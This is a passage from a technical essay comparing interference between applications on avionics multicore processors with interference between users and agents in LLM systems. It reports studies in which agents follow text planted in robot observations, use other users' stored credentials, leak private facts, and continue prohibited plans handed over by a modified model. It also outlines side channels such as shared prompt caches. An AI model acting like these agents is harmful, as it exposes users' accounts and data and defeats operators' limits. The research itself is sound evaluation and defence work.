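| All conventions | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% | 57% → 6% |

Cleaning worked well in Slack because the shared state was all conversation. In EHRAgent, cleaning removed the user's convention from the stored question but often left it in the code. For example, one user wanted to know how much a patient's breathing rate had changed, regardless of direction, so the agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. After cleaning, the stored question no longer showed this convention, but the code still followed it. A later user who needed the last reading minus the first got 26 instead of −1.

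Many of these failures would be hard to notice. Before cleaning, 98 percent of the failures on eICU were wrong answers, and in the other 2 percent the agent gave no answer. On MIMIC-III, which has a more complex database, 41 percent were missing answers, which a user would at least notice.

The rates of 57 to 71 percent are not estimates of how often this happens in real offices, because the agent was almost certain to see the conventions. EHRAgent's memory held only five records, including the one with the convention, and the harness retrieved the four most similar to the new question. Yang and colleagues also wrote the conventions to resemble the later questions. In a store with thousands of records, a search would often return other records.

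### Summaries that pass a filter

A harness may store summaries instead of whole conversations, and these can carry an influence that is hard to see in the text. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) simulated 200 pairs of online discussions between agents running GPT-4o-mini. In each pair, the first agent to reply had instructions to be hostile in one run and constructive in the other. The later agents had neutral instructions and saw a running summary along with the message they were answering.

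A classifier scored each text for toxicity from 0 to 1, and every summary stayed within the limit of 0.5. But the later agents' messages averaged 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one.

Part of this gap could have come from the message that each agent was answering. When the researchers hid that message and left only the summary, the gap was still 0.097. The gap also depended heavily on the model, and was only 0.015 with Llama-3.1-8B and no defences.

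Cleaning the finished summaries reduced the gap only to 0.086, because summarising had already removed most of the openly hostile wording. Cleaning each message before the agent summarised it reduced the gap to less than 0.001. As with EHRAgent's code, cleaning had to happen before the harmful content changed into a form the cleaner did not detect.

### One shared model call or several

Separate model calls should keep one agent's input from reaching another, since the model retains nothing between calls. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested this in a simulated kitchen where GPT-4o-mini controls two robots. By default, the model receives both robots' observations in a single call and outputs an action for each.

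The researchers planted misleading text in the first robot's observations and left the second robot's observations clean. In three of five runs with a shared call, the second robot took at least one of the harmful actions demanded in the text. It took none of them in the five runs with separate calls.

With only ten runs, all three affected runs would fall in the shared group about 8 percent of the time even if separate calls made no difference. The evidence is stronger with an earlier batch of five runs that also used a shared call, in which the second robot took a harmful action every time. Combining the batches gives eight of ten runs with a shared call against none of five with separate calls, which would happen by chance only 0.7 percent of the time. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because the two shared-call batches gave five of five and three of five under the same conditions.

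Text planted in the second robot's observations never affected the first robot. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the order of the observations, arguing that the model has already chosen the first robot's action by the time it reaches the planted text. That cannot be the full explanation, because a model reads its whole input before it writes anything, so designers should not rely on putting untrusted text last.

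The robots in the separate-call tests still shared a planner and a memory. When the researchers reworded the planted text to fit the second robot's task, that robot repeated the false warning in its stated reasons in four of five runs and acted on it in one.

### Facts that reach the wrong user

A two-run comparison can miss a leak that doesn't alter the result. If an agent tells the sales team about a planned dismissal while correctly answering a question about prices, comparing the prices from the two runs will show no difference. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels every fact in advance with whether the task needs it and which users may have it. An agent arranging a meeting, for example, may need to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that the employee has a medical appointment.

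The benchmark has 265 invented workplace scenarios. Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario three times with eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. When each user had an agent and the agents messaged each other directly, 10 to 34 percent of the facts meant to be withheld from a user reached that user's agent in at least one run, depending on the model.

Adding a shared memory store beside each agent's private one exposed more hidden facts to the wrong users. Across three levels of privacy instruction, agents using GPT-5.6 Sol found 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed, but the share of hidden facts that reached the wrong users rose from 15–28 percent to 36–50 percent. Agents sent fewer messages because they could read the shared store instead, so some of the exposure moved from the messages to the store.

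Models were good at leaving out obviously irrelevant facts. In tests, a single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol included only 0.2 percent of unrelated personal facts in the information it gathered for the task. But it included 36 percent of private details attached to something the task needed, and 43 percent of facts that seemed relevant but should not have affected the decision.

### Someone else's password

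The leak of a password may or may not lead to harm, so So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, measured three events separately. Another user's credential enters the context window (exposure), the agent acts in that user's account (use), and something in the account changes (change). In their experiment each event requires the one before it, so the probabilities multiply:

P(change) = P(exposure) × P(use, given exposure) × P(change, given use)

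One experiment used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, and put 763 of the users' past logins into one memory store. For 84.7 percent of the apps that tasks required, a search of the store returned another user's credential among the top five results. Only giving each user a separate store eliminated this exposure.

The agents rarely used these credentials. DeepSeek Flash acted in another person's account in three of 60 runs with one ordinary wording of the notes, and in none with a second ordinary wording. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5 only with the first wording, and it did so in none of 30 runs.

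So and colleagues then ran a harder test of 35 tasks, in which they replaced the user's own credential for one app with another person's, without naming the owner. Each of the seven models used it in 28 to 33 of the 35 runs, compared with none when the agents had no memory. For Sonnet, the chance of exposure was 1 by design. It used the credential in 31 of 35 runs, and the other person's account changed in 15 of those 31, so the overall probability of a change was 1 × 31/35 × 15/31, or 43 percent. This understates the harm, because an agent can read someone's email without changing the account.

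The wording of the memory had a large effect. The table shows how many of the 35 runs involved another person's account.

| How the memory presents the login | Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek Flash | GPT-5.4 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record without an owner | 31 | 31 | 28 | 28 |
| Record with the owner's name at the end | 28 | 23 | 15 | 0 |
| Note about an earlier session, without an owner | 20 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
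| The same note, beginning with the owner's name | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 305 pairs of runs across all seven models and two sets of tasks, naming the credential's owner in otherwise identical notes reduced misuse from 92 runs to 1. Keeping the user's own credential beside the other person's also nearly eliminated misuse. But when the notes wrongly named the current user as the owner, DeepSeek used the credential in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19 of 35. The harness should therefore take the owner's name from a verified login, and use it in addition to separate stores.

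Checking only whether the agent completed its task would have missed some of the harm. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official check while using someone else's account. One agent bought the right earbuds with another person's saved card and passed all nine tests. A two-run comparison can detect this only if it compares the state of the other user's account as well as the task result.

### Shared tools and shared networks

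Tools can carry settings from one agent to another. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) gives the example of an agent that registers a date-conversion tool with a preference for the format 2026-12-05. Another agent later calls the tool by name and expects 12/05/2026. The call succeeds, so an ordinary log records no error.

Wang planted false facts, preferences, instructions and writing styles, and measured how often 20 models adopted them. Adoption rates ranged from 20 to 100 percent. They fell to zero when Wang removed the link between a tool's name and its behaviour. This result is partly due to the experiment's design, because removing the link also removed the path for the planted content. In a separate set of 6,000 runs, agents completed 74.7 percent of tasks without shared tool state and about 74.5 percent with it.

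These results are weaker evidence about ordinary sharing than those of Yang and colleagues, because Wang planted the content. Many of the models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are also old. Wang withdrew several statistical tests that had appeared in earlier versions, in one case because the result could not be reproduced from the saved data.

Wang's work also shows how a poor measure can create false positives. One planted claim was that Lyon is the capital of France, and a keyword detector flagged answers that corrected it because they contained the word "Lyon". On questions of fact, the detector had an 83 percent false-positive rate when checked against a language model judge.

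Testers can examine some channels without running a language model. Developers often evaluate many copies of an agent at once, each in a container, which is a restricted environment on a shared computer. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) checked whether such containers were really separate in 14 public deployments, probing some of them directly.

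The default settings of mini-SWE-agent, an evaluation tool, put two containers on the same network. The researchers created a random marker in one container and read it from the other, and did this three times with a new marker each time. The marker must have crossed the network, because the second container had no copy of its own and an attempt to read a marker before the first container made it available had failed. Turning off the second container's network blocked the transfer. Another tool, Harbor, gives each container a separate network, and the same kind of request timed out.

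This test is the closest agent counterpart to writing past the end of a partition's memory. The result is a clear yes or no, and a failure identifies the channel. But the test covers only the channels that testers think to try. Wu and colleagues also found that two attempts at the same task could overwrite each other's files during scoring in SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, which a network test would not have revealed. In their network test, they gave the second container the first one's address, so the result does not show that an agent would find the channel by itself.

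### Bad behaviour that passes through open channels

Agents may also influence each other through channels that the operator opened on purpose. Wu and colleagues gave agents 20 tasks in which they had to continue another agent's work. A modified model had written the earlier steps, which ended just before a prohibited action. Across four model configurations, agents carried out prohibited actions in 0 to 5 percent of normal tasks and in 40 to 95 percent of the tasks they took over. The rates in the takeover tasks were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers directly asked the same agents to take the prohibited action.

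Partitioning would not prevent this if the agents are allowed to take over each other's work, just as it does not stop a wrong fuel quantity from passing through a permitted port. Operators would have to limit what one agent can hand to another, or make each agent less likely to continue a prohibited plan.

### How often the answer would have changed anyway

Most of these studies set the model's temperature, which controls randomness in its choice of words, to zero, but this does not make an agent's behavior fully repeatable. In one study, So and colleagues ran the same condition three times on the same 30 tasks. DeepSeek acted in another person's account on 18, 14 and 22 of the tasks, and Sonnet did so on 27, 22 and 26. Someone who ran the condition only twice, with a small change in between, might have attributed a difference of eight tasks in DeepSeek's results to that change.

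Choosing tasks that succeeded once doesn't rule out random failures. If 50 of 100 tasks always succeed without another user's data and the other 50 succeed 60 percent of the time, testers who run each task once without that data would keep about 80 tasks, 50 reliable and 30 unreliable. If they ran those 80 again under the same conditions, about 12, or 15 percent, would fail. So if 57 percent failed with another user's record present, only about 42 percentage points would be due to the record.

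Yang and colleagues selected their tasks in this way and did not report how often the clean runs failed when repeated, so the true effect could be smaller than the published rates. Random failures are unlikely to explain most of their results, though, because many of the wrong answers matched the earlier user's convention. For instance, one agent replied "nonzero" to a question whose answer was 1, after another user had asked for only "zero" or "nonzero".

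Testers would measure this background variation by running each task at least twice without the other user's data and once with it, in random order. The runs without the data would differ from each other only by chance. Subtracting the rate of those differences from the rate at which results differ between runs with and without the data gives an estimate of that user's influence.

In *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, a study of corrupted documents, Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026) included a control of this kind. They recorded the sequence of steps in each run. To compare two runs, they counted the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one sequence into the other, then divided by the length of the longer sequence. If a clean run has three steps and another run has the same three plus six more, the difference is 6/9, or 0.67.

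They ran 20 tasks five times each without corruption. The median difference between these clean runs was 0 and the mean was 0.05, so most runs of a task followed the same path, but some did not. A neighbour that produced an average difference of 0.05 would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance.

Mazhar and colleagues also found that an agent's path and its answer can change independently. In 40.3 percent of their 614 pairs of clean and corrupted runs, the corrupted run took a different path but still reached the right answer. In another 15.3 percent, it took a similar path but reached a wrong answer. Testers therefore need separate baselines for the path and the answer.

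Any extra text may change what a model does, so a further control would replace the other user's record with a harmless one of similar length. In the "last year" example, testers could store user B's question without the words "past 12 months". If user C's answer changed only when those words were present, the convention would be the cause. The constructive first speaker in the discussion experiments was a control of this kind.

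Some outcomes hardly need a baseline because they almost never happen by chance. A login to a stranger's account has few possible causes, unlike a wrong number in an answer. In So and colleagues' experiments, agents without a memory store never acted in another person's account in 500 runs, so by the 3/*n* rule the background rate is probably below 0.6 percent.

### Counting pairs

Running the same tasks under both conditions makes small experiments more informative. So and colleagues used 35 tasks in which usernames were phone numbers, so an agent could not guess the owner from the username. DeepSeek misused an unnamed credential in 17 tasks and a named one in none. The other 18 tasks had the same result both ways, so they say nothing about which wording is safer. If the wording made no difference, each of the 17 tasks would have been equally likely to favour either version. The probability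 that all 17 favour the same one is

2 × (½)¹⁷ ≈ 0.000015

Detecting smaller effects requires many more runs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in errors from 5 to 10 percent, testers need about 430 independent runs of each kind at the usual 5 percent significance level. An increase of this size would matter to an office that handles thousands of invoices, but testers would almost certainly miss it with five robot runs.

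Repeated runs of one task are not independent evidence. Yang and colleagues wrote 34 conventions, which yielded at most 306 runs, but the low rate of 20 percent for processing conventions in Slack rests on three conventions, and a different three might have given a very different rate. The researchers also chose pairs that were likely to conflict. This is a good way to find faults, like testing a kernel with a timer interval of one microsecond, but the resulting rate applies only to pairs chosen that way.

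Selecting tasks that already succeed also excludes every task that another user's data might have helped, so the experiment can find only harm. If testers included tasks that fail without shared data, they could count improvements too and see what the office would lose by separating its departments.

The age of the models also limits the results. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o, and the robot study and the main discussion experiments used GPT-4o-mini. Both models are far behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models are not always safer. GPT-6 Sol used the ownerless credential record in 33 of 35 runs, the most of any model in that test, although it rarely acted on notes about earlier sessions. Testers need to repeat these experiments whenever the model changes, even if the harness stays the same.

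### Influence that users want

On an aircraft, the integrator lists the permitted connections before the test, so engineers know which effects to expect. Most agent experiments have no such list, so researchers have to judge whether each change is harmful.

In one of Yang and colleagues' Slack examples, a user asks the assistant to post meeting notes in #general. The assistant explains that the channel is only for official announcements, and the user agrees. Later, a different user asks it to find the channel with the most members and post a survey there. The assistant posts the survey in #random instead of #general, which the researchers count as contamination. But if the rule about #general applies to the whole workspace, a good human assistant would have remembered it too, though they would probably have explained why they weren't following the request. The experiment shows that the earlier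 conversation changed the result, but whether it should have depends on the office's rules.

An improvement can also be a sign of interference. When the second kitchen robot followed planted text, the first did 35 percent more work on the task than in normal runs. Under the Alternative Gold Standard, this would be a violation unless the designers had intended one robot to compensate for the other.

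Testers could avoid such arguments by writing down the permitted effects before they run anything. For the office assistant, they might state that personnel's list of public holidays may affect finance's answers, but that a discount from sales may not unless finance has approved it. The labels in PiSAs do this for disclosure by specifying who may see a fact. Human reviewers matched these labels in 80.6 percent of cases, so a measured leak rate depends partly on who wrote the rules.

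## Measurements of interference on shared processors and model servers

A fixed schedule separates applications in time only if the processor runs one of them at a time. Newer processors have several cores that each execute their own instructions, so the displays can run on one core while the maintenance log runs on another. Ruiz notes in *A Certifiable Approach to Multicore Using Ada* that avionics suppliers had begun adopting multicore processors by the early 2010s because they needed more computing power and single-core processors were becoming scarce.

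### Where the cores meet

Suppose the displays need a number from main memory. The core first checks its private cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. If the number isn't there, the request goes to a larger cache that all the cores share. If it isn't there either, the request goes over a bus to the memory controller, which orders the requests from all the cores.

The log can delay the displays at every stage. Its data can push the displays' data out of the shared cache, and its requests can keep the bus busy. The log can also delay the displays in main memory, which is divided into banks that each have only one row of data open at a time. Tabish, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *An Analyzable Inter-core Communication Framework for High-Performance Multicore Embedded Systems*, explain that reading from an open row is much faster than reading from one that must first be opened. Two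 programs that use different rows of the same bank therefore slow each other down.

The memory management unit doesn't prevent these delays, because the log uses only its own memory. Kernel proofs that leave out timing don't rule them out either, and Rapita Systems points out that an ARINC 653 schedule cannot prevent them on its own. The program that causes the delay may show no sign of it in its own performance. *Memory Performance Attacks* describes an experiment in which one program on a dual-core computer slowed another by a factor of 2.9 without slowing down much itself.

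### The regulators' objectives

CAST-32A, a 2016 position paper from the same group of regulators' specialists as CAST-2, addressed multicore processors. EASA based AMC 20-193 on it in 2022, and the FAA followed with AC 20-193 in January 2024. Green Hills Software, which sells an operating system for aircraft, describes AMC 20-193 and AC 20-193 as substantially identical.

The FAA's AC 20-193, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), applies when at least two cores are active and the hardware or any application is at Level A, B or C. It exempts cores that run in lockstep, executing the same software so that the hardware can compare their results. It does not cover systems that move applications between cores during operation. It also does not cover simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs several streams of instructions, because the FAA thinks regulators and industry know too little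 about it.

The FAA defines three terms:

- **Interference channel:** a property of the platform that may cause interference between applications or tasks.
- **Robust resource partitioning:** the DO-178C conditions on contamination and hardware failures hold, and no partition can use more than its share of a resource.
- **Robust time partitioning:** no partition uses more than its allotted execution time, whether the other cores are all idle or all busy.

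The guidance has nine objectives. For Level A and B systems, applicants must identify the interference channels and verify that their countermeasures work. They must also show that the software's combined demands never exceed what the processor and its internal connections can supply, and verify that every application works correctly and finishes on time while all the others are running. Level C systems are exempt from the objective on combined demand. Their developers may also skip the channel analysis if the safety analysis doesn't require robust partitioning, but then they must test all the software together.

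An applicant who has verified both kinds of robust partitioning may test each application and work out its worst-case execution time separately. Otherwise, any application with unresolved interference needs testing on the real processor with everything else running. The FAA prefers the real processor to a simulation because the mechanisms that cause interference are proprietary, so a simulation is less likely to reproduce them. In the earlier example, verified partitioning could let the applicant add the brake-temperature monitor on a spare core without retesting the displays' timing.

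### How engineers measure interference

Engineers begin by listing the interference channels. Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues (2026), in *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*, did this for the Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer with four cores. They used its manuals to build a model of which components start, carry or receive memory requests, then used the model to find requests that could interfere with each other.

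As expected, the analysis identified the shared cache, the bus and main memory as sources of interference. It also identified the private caches, because on this chip everything in a core's private cache must also be in the shared cache. If another core pushes data out of the shared cache, the data disappears from the private cache too. The model is less detailed for devices such as the graphics processor, partly because the documentation contains little information about them.

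The next step is to write programs that load each channel as heavily as possible. Khelassi and colleagues used one that kept accessing the part of the shared cache that the victim used most, and another that saturated the bus and main memory. Each ran in an endless loop on its own core, and the researchers used the processor's counters to confirm that it produced the intended traffic.

They then timed the victim 100 times alone and 100 times under load. The slowdown is

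slowdown = time under load / time alone

Engineers can also run small test programs in pairs to check the model itself. If two requests that should be independent delay each other, the model is incomplete and needs correcting.

The last step is to turn the measurements into a limit. *Assurance of Multicore Processors* (Jean, Mutuel and Soulat, 2020), a Thales report for the FAA, proposes an "interference penalty", a percentage that the integrator adds to the worst-case time an application needs when it runs alone. If the fuel program needs at most 10 milliseconds alone and the penalty is 40 percent, the integrator has to allow 14 milliseconds, which fits the program's 15-millisecond window. With a 60 percent penalty, the program would need 16 milliseconds and would not fit.

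The penalty is hard to justify because not even the chip's manufacturer can test every combination of activity on a commercial multicore processor. Jean and colleagues suggest assuming that similar workloads usually cause similar slowdowns, then testing a spread of workloads. Isolated exceptions, which they call singularities, may remain. Testing can limit how much of the range of workloads they occupy, but cannot rule them out. XtratuM's timer fault, which appeared only at very short intervals, was such an exception.

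A platform supplier can promise a smaller penalty by restricting applications, for instance by limiting how often they access memory. That promise holds only for applications that comply, so the restriction belongs in the usage domain.

### Slowdowns on small computers

The largest slowdown comes from Bechtel and Yun's *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*. They ran a victim program on one core and up to three attacking programs on the others. Each attacker was a short loop that wrote to successive locations in an array too big for the shared cache. The table gives the largest slowdowns they measured while all the cores shared the whole cache.

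| Board | Core type | Victim | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 3 | Cortex-A53 | Artificial program that keeps reading from the shared cache | 346 times |
| Raspberry Pi 3 | Cortex-A53 | Computer-vision benchmarks | 81 times |
| Raspberry Pi 3 | Cortex-A53 | EEMBC benchmarks for embedded computers | 5.4 times |
| Odroid C2 | Cortex-A53 | Computer-vision benchmarks | 32 times |
| Odroid C2 | Cortex-A53 | EEMBC benchmarks | 3.9 times |
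| Odroid XU4 | Cortex-A15 | Both sets of benchmarks | 8 times |

With a 346-fold slowdown, a task that normally takes 20 milliseconds would take almost seven seconds. The EEMBC programs slowed down less because most of their data fits in the private cache. The result for the Cortex-A53 surprised Bechtel and Yun because engineers had believed simple cores like it were less vulnerable than complex ones like the Cortex-A15.

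Iorga, Sorensen and colleagues, in *Slow and Steady*, tried to reproduce Bechtel and Yun's slowdown factor of 346. On a fresh installation they got similar slowdowns, but they varied widely between runs, partly because the processor reduces its clock speed when it gets hot. Discarding runs that ended above 80°C cut the variation by 56 percent. Fixing the clock speed then cut the largest slowdown by 33 percent. With further controls, the slowdown was smaller than Bechtel and Yun's but still very large.

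Part of that 33 percent may be a real effect. Iorga and colleagues used a power-saving setting, which normally keeps the core at its lowest speed, so each wait for memory takes fewer core cycles. Engineers therefore need to measure at the clock speed the aircraft will use.

Iorga and colleagues also reported the 90th percentile of their measurements instead of the maximum, to exclude delays from unrelated system activity. This makes it easier to compare processors early in a project, which was their purpose. Using the 90th percentile for certification would be risky, because the slowest tenth of the runs might include the real worst case.

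They then ran an automated search for more damaging attackers on five boards. After about ten hours, the new attackers caused significantly larger slowdowns than Bechtel and Yun's in 35 of 105 combinations of benchmark and board, by a factor of up to 3.8. Testing with an expert's hand-written attacker can therefore underestimate the worst-case slowdown.

The search also showed that slowdowns measured on one chip do not reliably predict slowdowns on another. The Raspberry Pi 3 and the DragonBoard 410c both have four Cortex-A53 cores, but the best attackers slowed a cache-heavy program by a factor of 51.5 on the Raspberry Pi and only 2.2 on the DragonBoard.

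All these boards ran Linux, and none is an aircraft computer, so the figures do not predict the slowdown on any aircraft. The attacking programs were also deliberately extreme, but a faulty maintenance logging program that kept clearing a large area of its own memory would produce much the same memory traffic.

### Why dividing the cache did not help

Bechtel and Yun tested the obvious defence on the Raspberry Pi 3, giving each core its own part of the shared cache. With three attackers, the division reduced the share of the victim's requests that missed the cache from 20.25 to 0.32 percent, but the victim's slowdown rose slightly, from 346 to 371 times.

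Bechtel and Yun attribute the slowdown to a small buffer inside the cache. When a program changes data in the cache, the changed data must eventually be copied back to main memory, and it waits in this buffer until then. If the buffer fills up, the whole cache stops accepting requests, even for data it already holds, and the wait can last hundreds of processor cycles. Bechtel and Yun tested this explanation on a simulated processor, where enlarging the buffer reduced the slowdown.

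A partitioning analysis could easily miss the buffer. An engineer might list the shared cache in one row, give "divide it between the cores" as the mitigation, and verify that the cores no longer evict each other's data. That row would be correct, but the analysis would be incomplete without a separate row for the buffer.

### Limiting memory traffic and its cost

Bechtel and Yun got much better results by limiting how fast each attacking core could write. The operating system gave each core a fixed allowance at regular intervals, such as every millisecond, and stopped its programs once they had used it up. A limit of 100 megabytes of writes per second reduced the slowdown from 346 times to 1.34 times, and a limit of 50 megabytes per second reduced it to 1.2 times.

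The limit of 100 megabytes per second is just over 1 percent of the board's peak memory bandwidth. Most of the benchmarks hardly slowed down under it, because they write little and Bechtel and Yun set a separate, higher limit for reads. A program that writes a lot would run much slower, even when the other cores were idle.

Communication between cores adds to the overhead of isolating them. Tabish and colleagues gave each core of an eight-core NXP P4080 processor its own memory banks and an equal share of the bandwidth. In their worked example, each core can make 2,520 transfers of 64 bytes per millisecond. But cores with separate banks cannot exchange messages through memory, so one core must be dedicated to copying data between the other seven.

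Seven cores form 7 × 6 = 42 sender-receiver pairs, and each transfer needs one read and one write. If the copying core uses its entire allowance, each pair gets 2,520 / (2 × 42) = 30 transfers, or 1,920 bytes per millisecond. This arrangement dedicates one of the computer's eight cores to copying fairly small messages.

Engineers can also keep programs that slow each other down from running at the same time. Khelassi and colleagues propose measuring the slowdown for each pair of programs and using the results to decide which may run together. Keeping programs apart leaves cores idle while some programs wait. Sonnenfeld (2025) notes in *Interference Channels and Their Mitigation in Modern Systems on Chip* that some systems go as far as using only one core of a multicore processor, which gives up the benefit of the others.

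For some shared resources, engineers can calculate a limit. Ruiz describes a lock that serves cores in the order they ask for it. With *n* cores, the longest wait is

*B* = (*n* − 1) × *C*

where *C* is the longest time that any core holds the lock. With four cores and a longest hold of 5 microseconds, no core waits more than 15. The calculation still depends on measurement, because a core that is waiting for memory takes longer to release the lock.

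### Bounded interference and the first approvals

These methods reduce interference but do not eliminate it. If neighbouring programs make a program take 1.2 times as long, that violates the Alternative Gold Standard, but not the FAA's definition of robust time partitioning, provided the program stays within its allotted time. In practice, robust partitioning on a multicore processor therefore means that engineers have put a limit on interference and planned for it.

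The definition would be weak by itself, because a timer that stops the fuel program after 15 milliseconds keeps it within its allotted time even if it hasn't finished its calculation. A separate objective covers this case by requiring every application to finish on time. The FAA also recommends considering a "safety net" outside the processor that can detect and contain its failures, since complex chips may have unintended functions.

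Regulators have approved multicore equipment for the most critical software. Green Hills Software (2025) lists the PU-3000 avionics computer, authorised in March 2021, and the MFD-3068 display, authorised in May 2021, as the world's first such equipment. Both run the company's operating system, and the company states that they met Level A and the CAST-32A objectives. The MFD-3068 can drive a pilot's primary flight display and runs applications of different criticality. These authorisations don't show how much the cores interfere with each other, because an applicant can meet the objectives by testing all the software together instead of demonstrating robust partitioning.

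### Delays on a model server

A model server also runs unrelated work at the same time. Producing each token requires reading the model's weights from memory, so the server batches requests and reads the weights once per step for all of them. Each step adds a token to every answer in the batch, and new requests join as others finish.

Suppose the office assistant's server can process 32 requests at once, each answer has at most 500 tokens, and a step with a full batch takes at most 40 milliseconds. An answer then takes up to 20 seconds. If personnel submits 4,000 job applications first and the server handles requests in order of arrival, finance's one-line question waits for 125 batches, which take up to about 42 minutes.

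The operator could let personnel use at most 24 of the 32 places. Finance's question would then start almost immediately and finish in roughly 20 seconds, if the other departments left a place free. This works like a limit on memory traffic and has the same drawback, that reserved capacity may go unused. The 40-millisecond figure also has to come from a test under full load, with the longest inputs the server accepts, just as engineers measure an aircraft processor under the worst interference.

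### Answers that depend on the size of the batch

Other users' requests can change an answer as well as delay it. In exact arithmetic, requests in the same batch would not affect each other's results. But computers round after each operation, so the order of operations matters. With three significant digits, (0.1 + 1,000) − 1,000 gives 0, while 0.1 + (1,000 − 1,000) gives 0.1. The server's software often divides long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding and can change which of two nearly equal candidates becomes the next token.

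Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). It sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen model 1,000 times, with the temperature at zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

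The company fixed this by rewriting the routines for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention so that they add numbers in the same order for any batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds (62 percent longer) with the improved version of the fix.

This would remove a source of background variation from the two-run comparisons in the previous section. If finance's answer changed after a salesperson's note entered the memory store, testers could rule out the other requests on the server as the cause. The model, hardware and software version would have to stay the same, and any tools return the same results.

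The fix also gives a stronger guarantee than a limit on slowdown, because it prevents the rest of the batch from having any effect on the answer. However, it does not limit delay, and it makes every request slower to process.

### Prompt caches shared between customers

Many requests begin with the same text, such as an operator's instructions. A server can keep the intermediate results for that text and reuse them for later requests that begin with it. This should not change the answer, but the first token arrives sooner.

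If customers share this cache, one customer's activity affects another's response times. Gu, Li and colleagues tested for this in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). They sent a prompt from one account, sent it again from another, and compared the response times for the repeated prompts with those for new ones. Without sharing, the two sets of times should have had the same distribution. They found caches shared between users at seven providers, including OpenAI.

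Faster answers reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning, though the speed itself is harmless. For example, someone in sales could guess the opening of a dismissal letter, send it, and learn from a quick reply that the personnel department had been working on one. The guess must match the original exactly, so this works best for standard forms with only a name to fill in.

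A separate cache for each customer removes the effect between customers, but some computation has to be repeated. The office assistant would need a separate cache for each department, because a provider that separates customers may still treat the whole company as one customer. The audit shows that outsiders can detect this channel without access to the server. But its measurements date from 2024 and providers can change their caching, so a customer who relies on separate caches would have to repeat the test.

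### Experts with limited room

In some models, one request can change another's answer through more than rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Some designs limit how many tokens an expert can process in each batch. Once an expert is full, further tokens go to another expert or skip the layer.

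Suppose an expert has room for ten tokens. If a stranger's request fills all ten places, a token from finance's request has to go elsewhere, and the model may produce a different answer. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) demonstrated an attack of this kind in a small, artificial setting. The attack requires the two requests to be in the same batch, which an outsider usually cannot arrange. Ordinary requests could also fill an expert by accident, although the effect on the answer would be unpredictable.

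A server can avoid the problem by processing every token with the experts that the router chose, however many tokens arrive. A popular expert then takes longer, so heavy load delays the answer instead of possibly changing it. Alternatively, the server can apply the limit to each request separately, so that tokens from other requests don't count toward it.

### What each operator can limit

The table sets out the strongest limit for each channel and its cost.

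| Channel | Effect of a neighbour | Strongest limit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caches, bus and memory of an aircraft processor | Slower execution | A measured penalty, with limits on memory traffic | Unused memory capacity and processor time |
| Lock shared by several cores | Longer waits | A calculated maximum, if the longest hold is known | Waiting in turn |
| Places on a model server | Longer waits | Reserved places, short answers and a measured step time | Places that stand empty |
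| Arithmetic in a batch | Different wording | No effect, if the order of operations is fixed | 62 percent more time in one test |
| Prompt cache | Faster replies that reveal a shared beginning | No effect between users with separate caches | Repeated computation |
| Room in an expert | Different answer | No effect, if requests don't compete for places | Longer processing when many tokens need one expert |

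Delay is the hardest effect of interference to limit on both avionics processors and model servers. The aircraft integrator knows which applications will run and can measure the processor in its final configuration. The operator of a model server doesn't know the requests in advance, but can cap their length and number.

Interference that changes the content of answers is easier to prevent and detect on a model server than on a shared processor. The server's operator can keep the arithmetic in a fixed order, and anyone who can resend a request under different loads can check whether the answers match. A customer who rents the model can run that test too, but usually cannot choose the server's software or find out when the provider changes it.

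## Isolation failures in aircraft and agent systems in service

In service, aircraft and AI systems meet conditions that engineers did not think to test, such as an aircraft staying switched on for two months or a sudden rise in cancelled requests. In the best-documented failures of both, the fault lay in shared infrastructure, not in a hosted application or a model.

### Two airliners that needed regular restarts

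The Boeing 787's common core system checks the age of data crossing the aircraft's network. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), which operators must follow, addresses a fault that could disable this check after 51 days of continuous power.

A missing age check becomes dangerous when combined with a second fault. For example, if a network switch fails and the displays stop receiving new airspeed readings, the age check should mark the last reading as out of date. Without the check, the displays could keep showing that reading as valid.

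The network carries all the flight-critical data, and the FAA listed several potentially catastrophic results. Both pilots could see the wrong altitude or attitude (the aircraft's tilt), or see the wrong airspeed and lose the stall or overspeed warning at the same time. The readings for both engines could also be wrong.

Operators had to switch the aircraft's power off and on at regular intervals, which the FAA expected to take one hour of work and cost $85 each time. The FAA called this an interim measure. It did not explain why the check stops after 51 days or describe any flight on which a crew saw wrong data.

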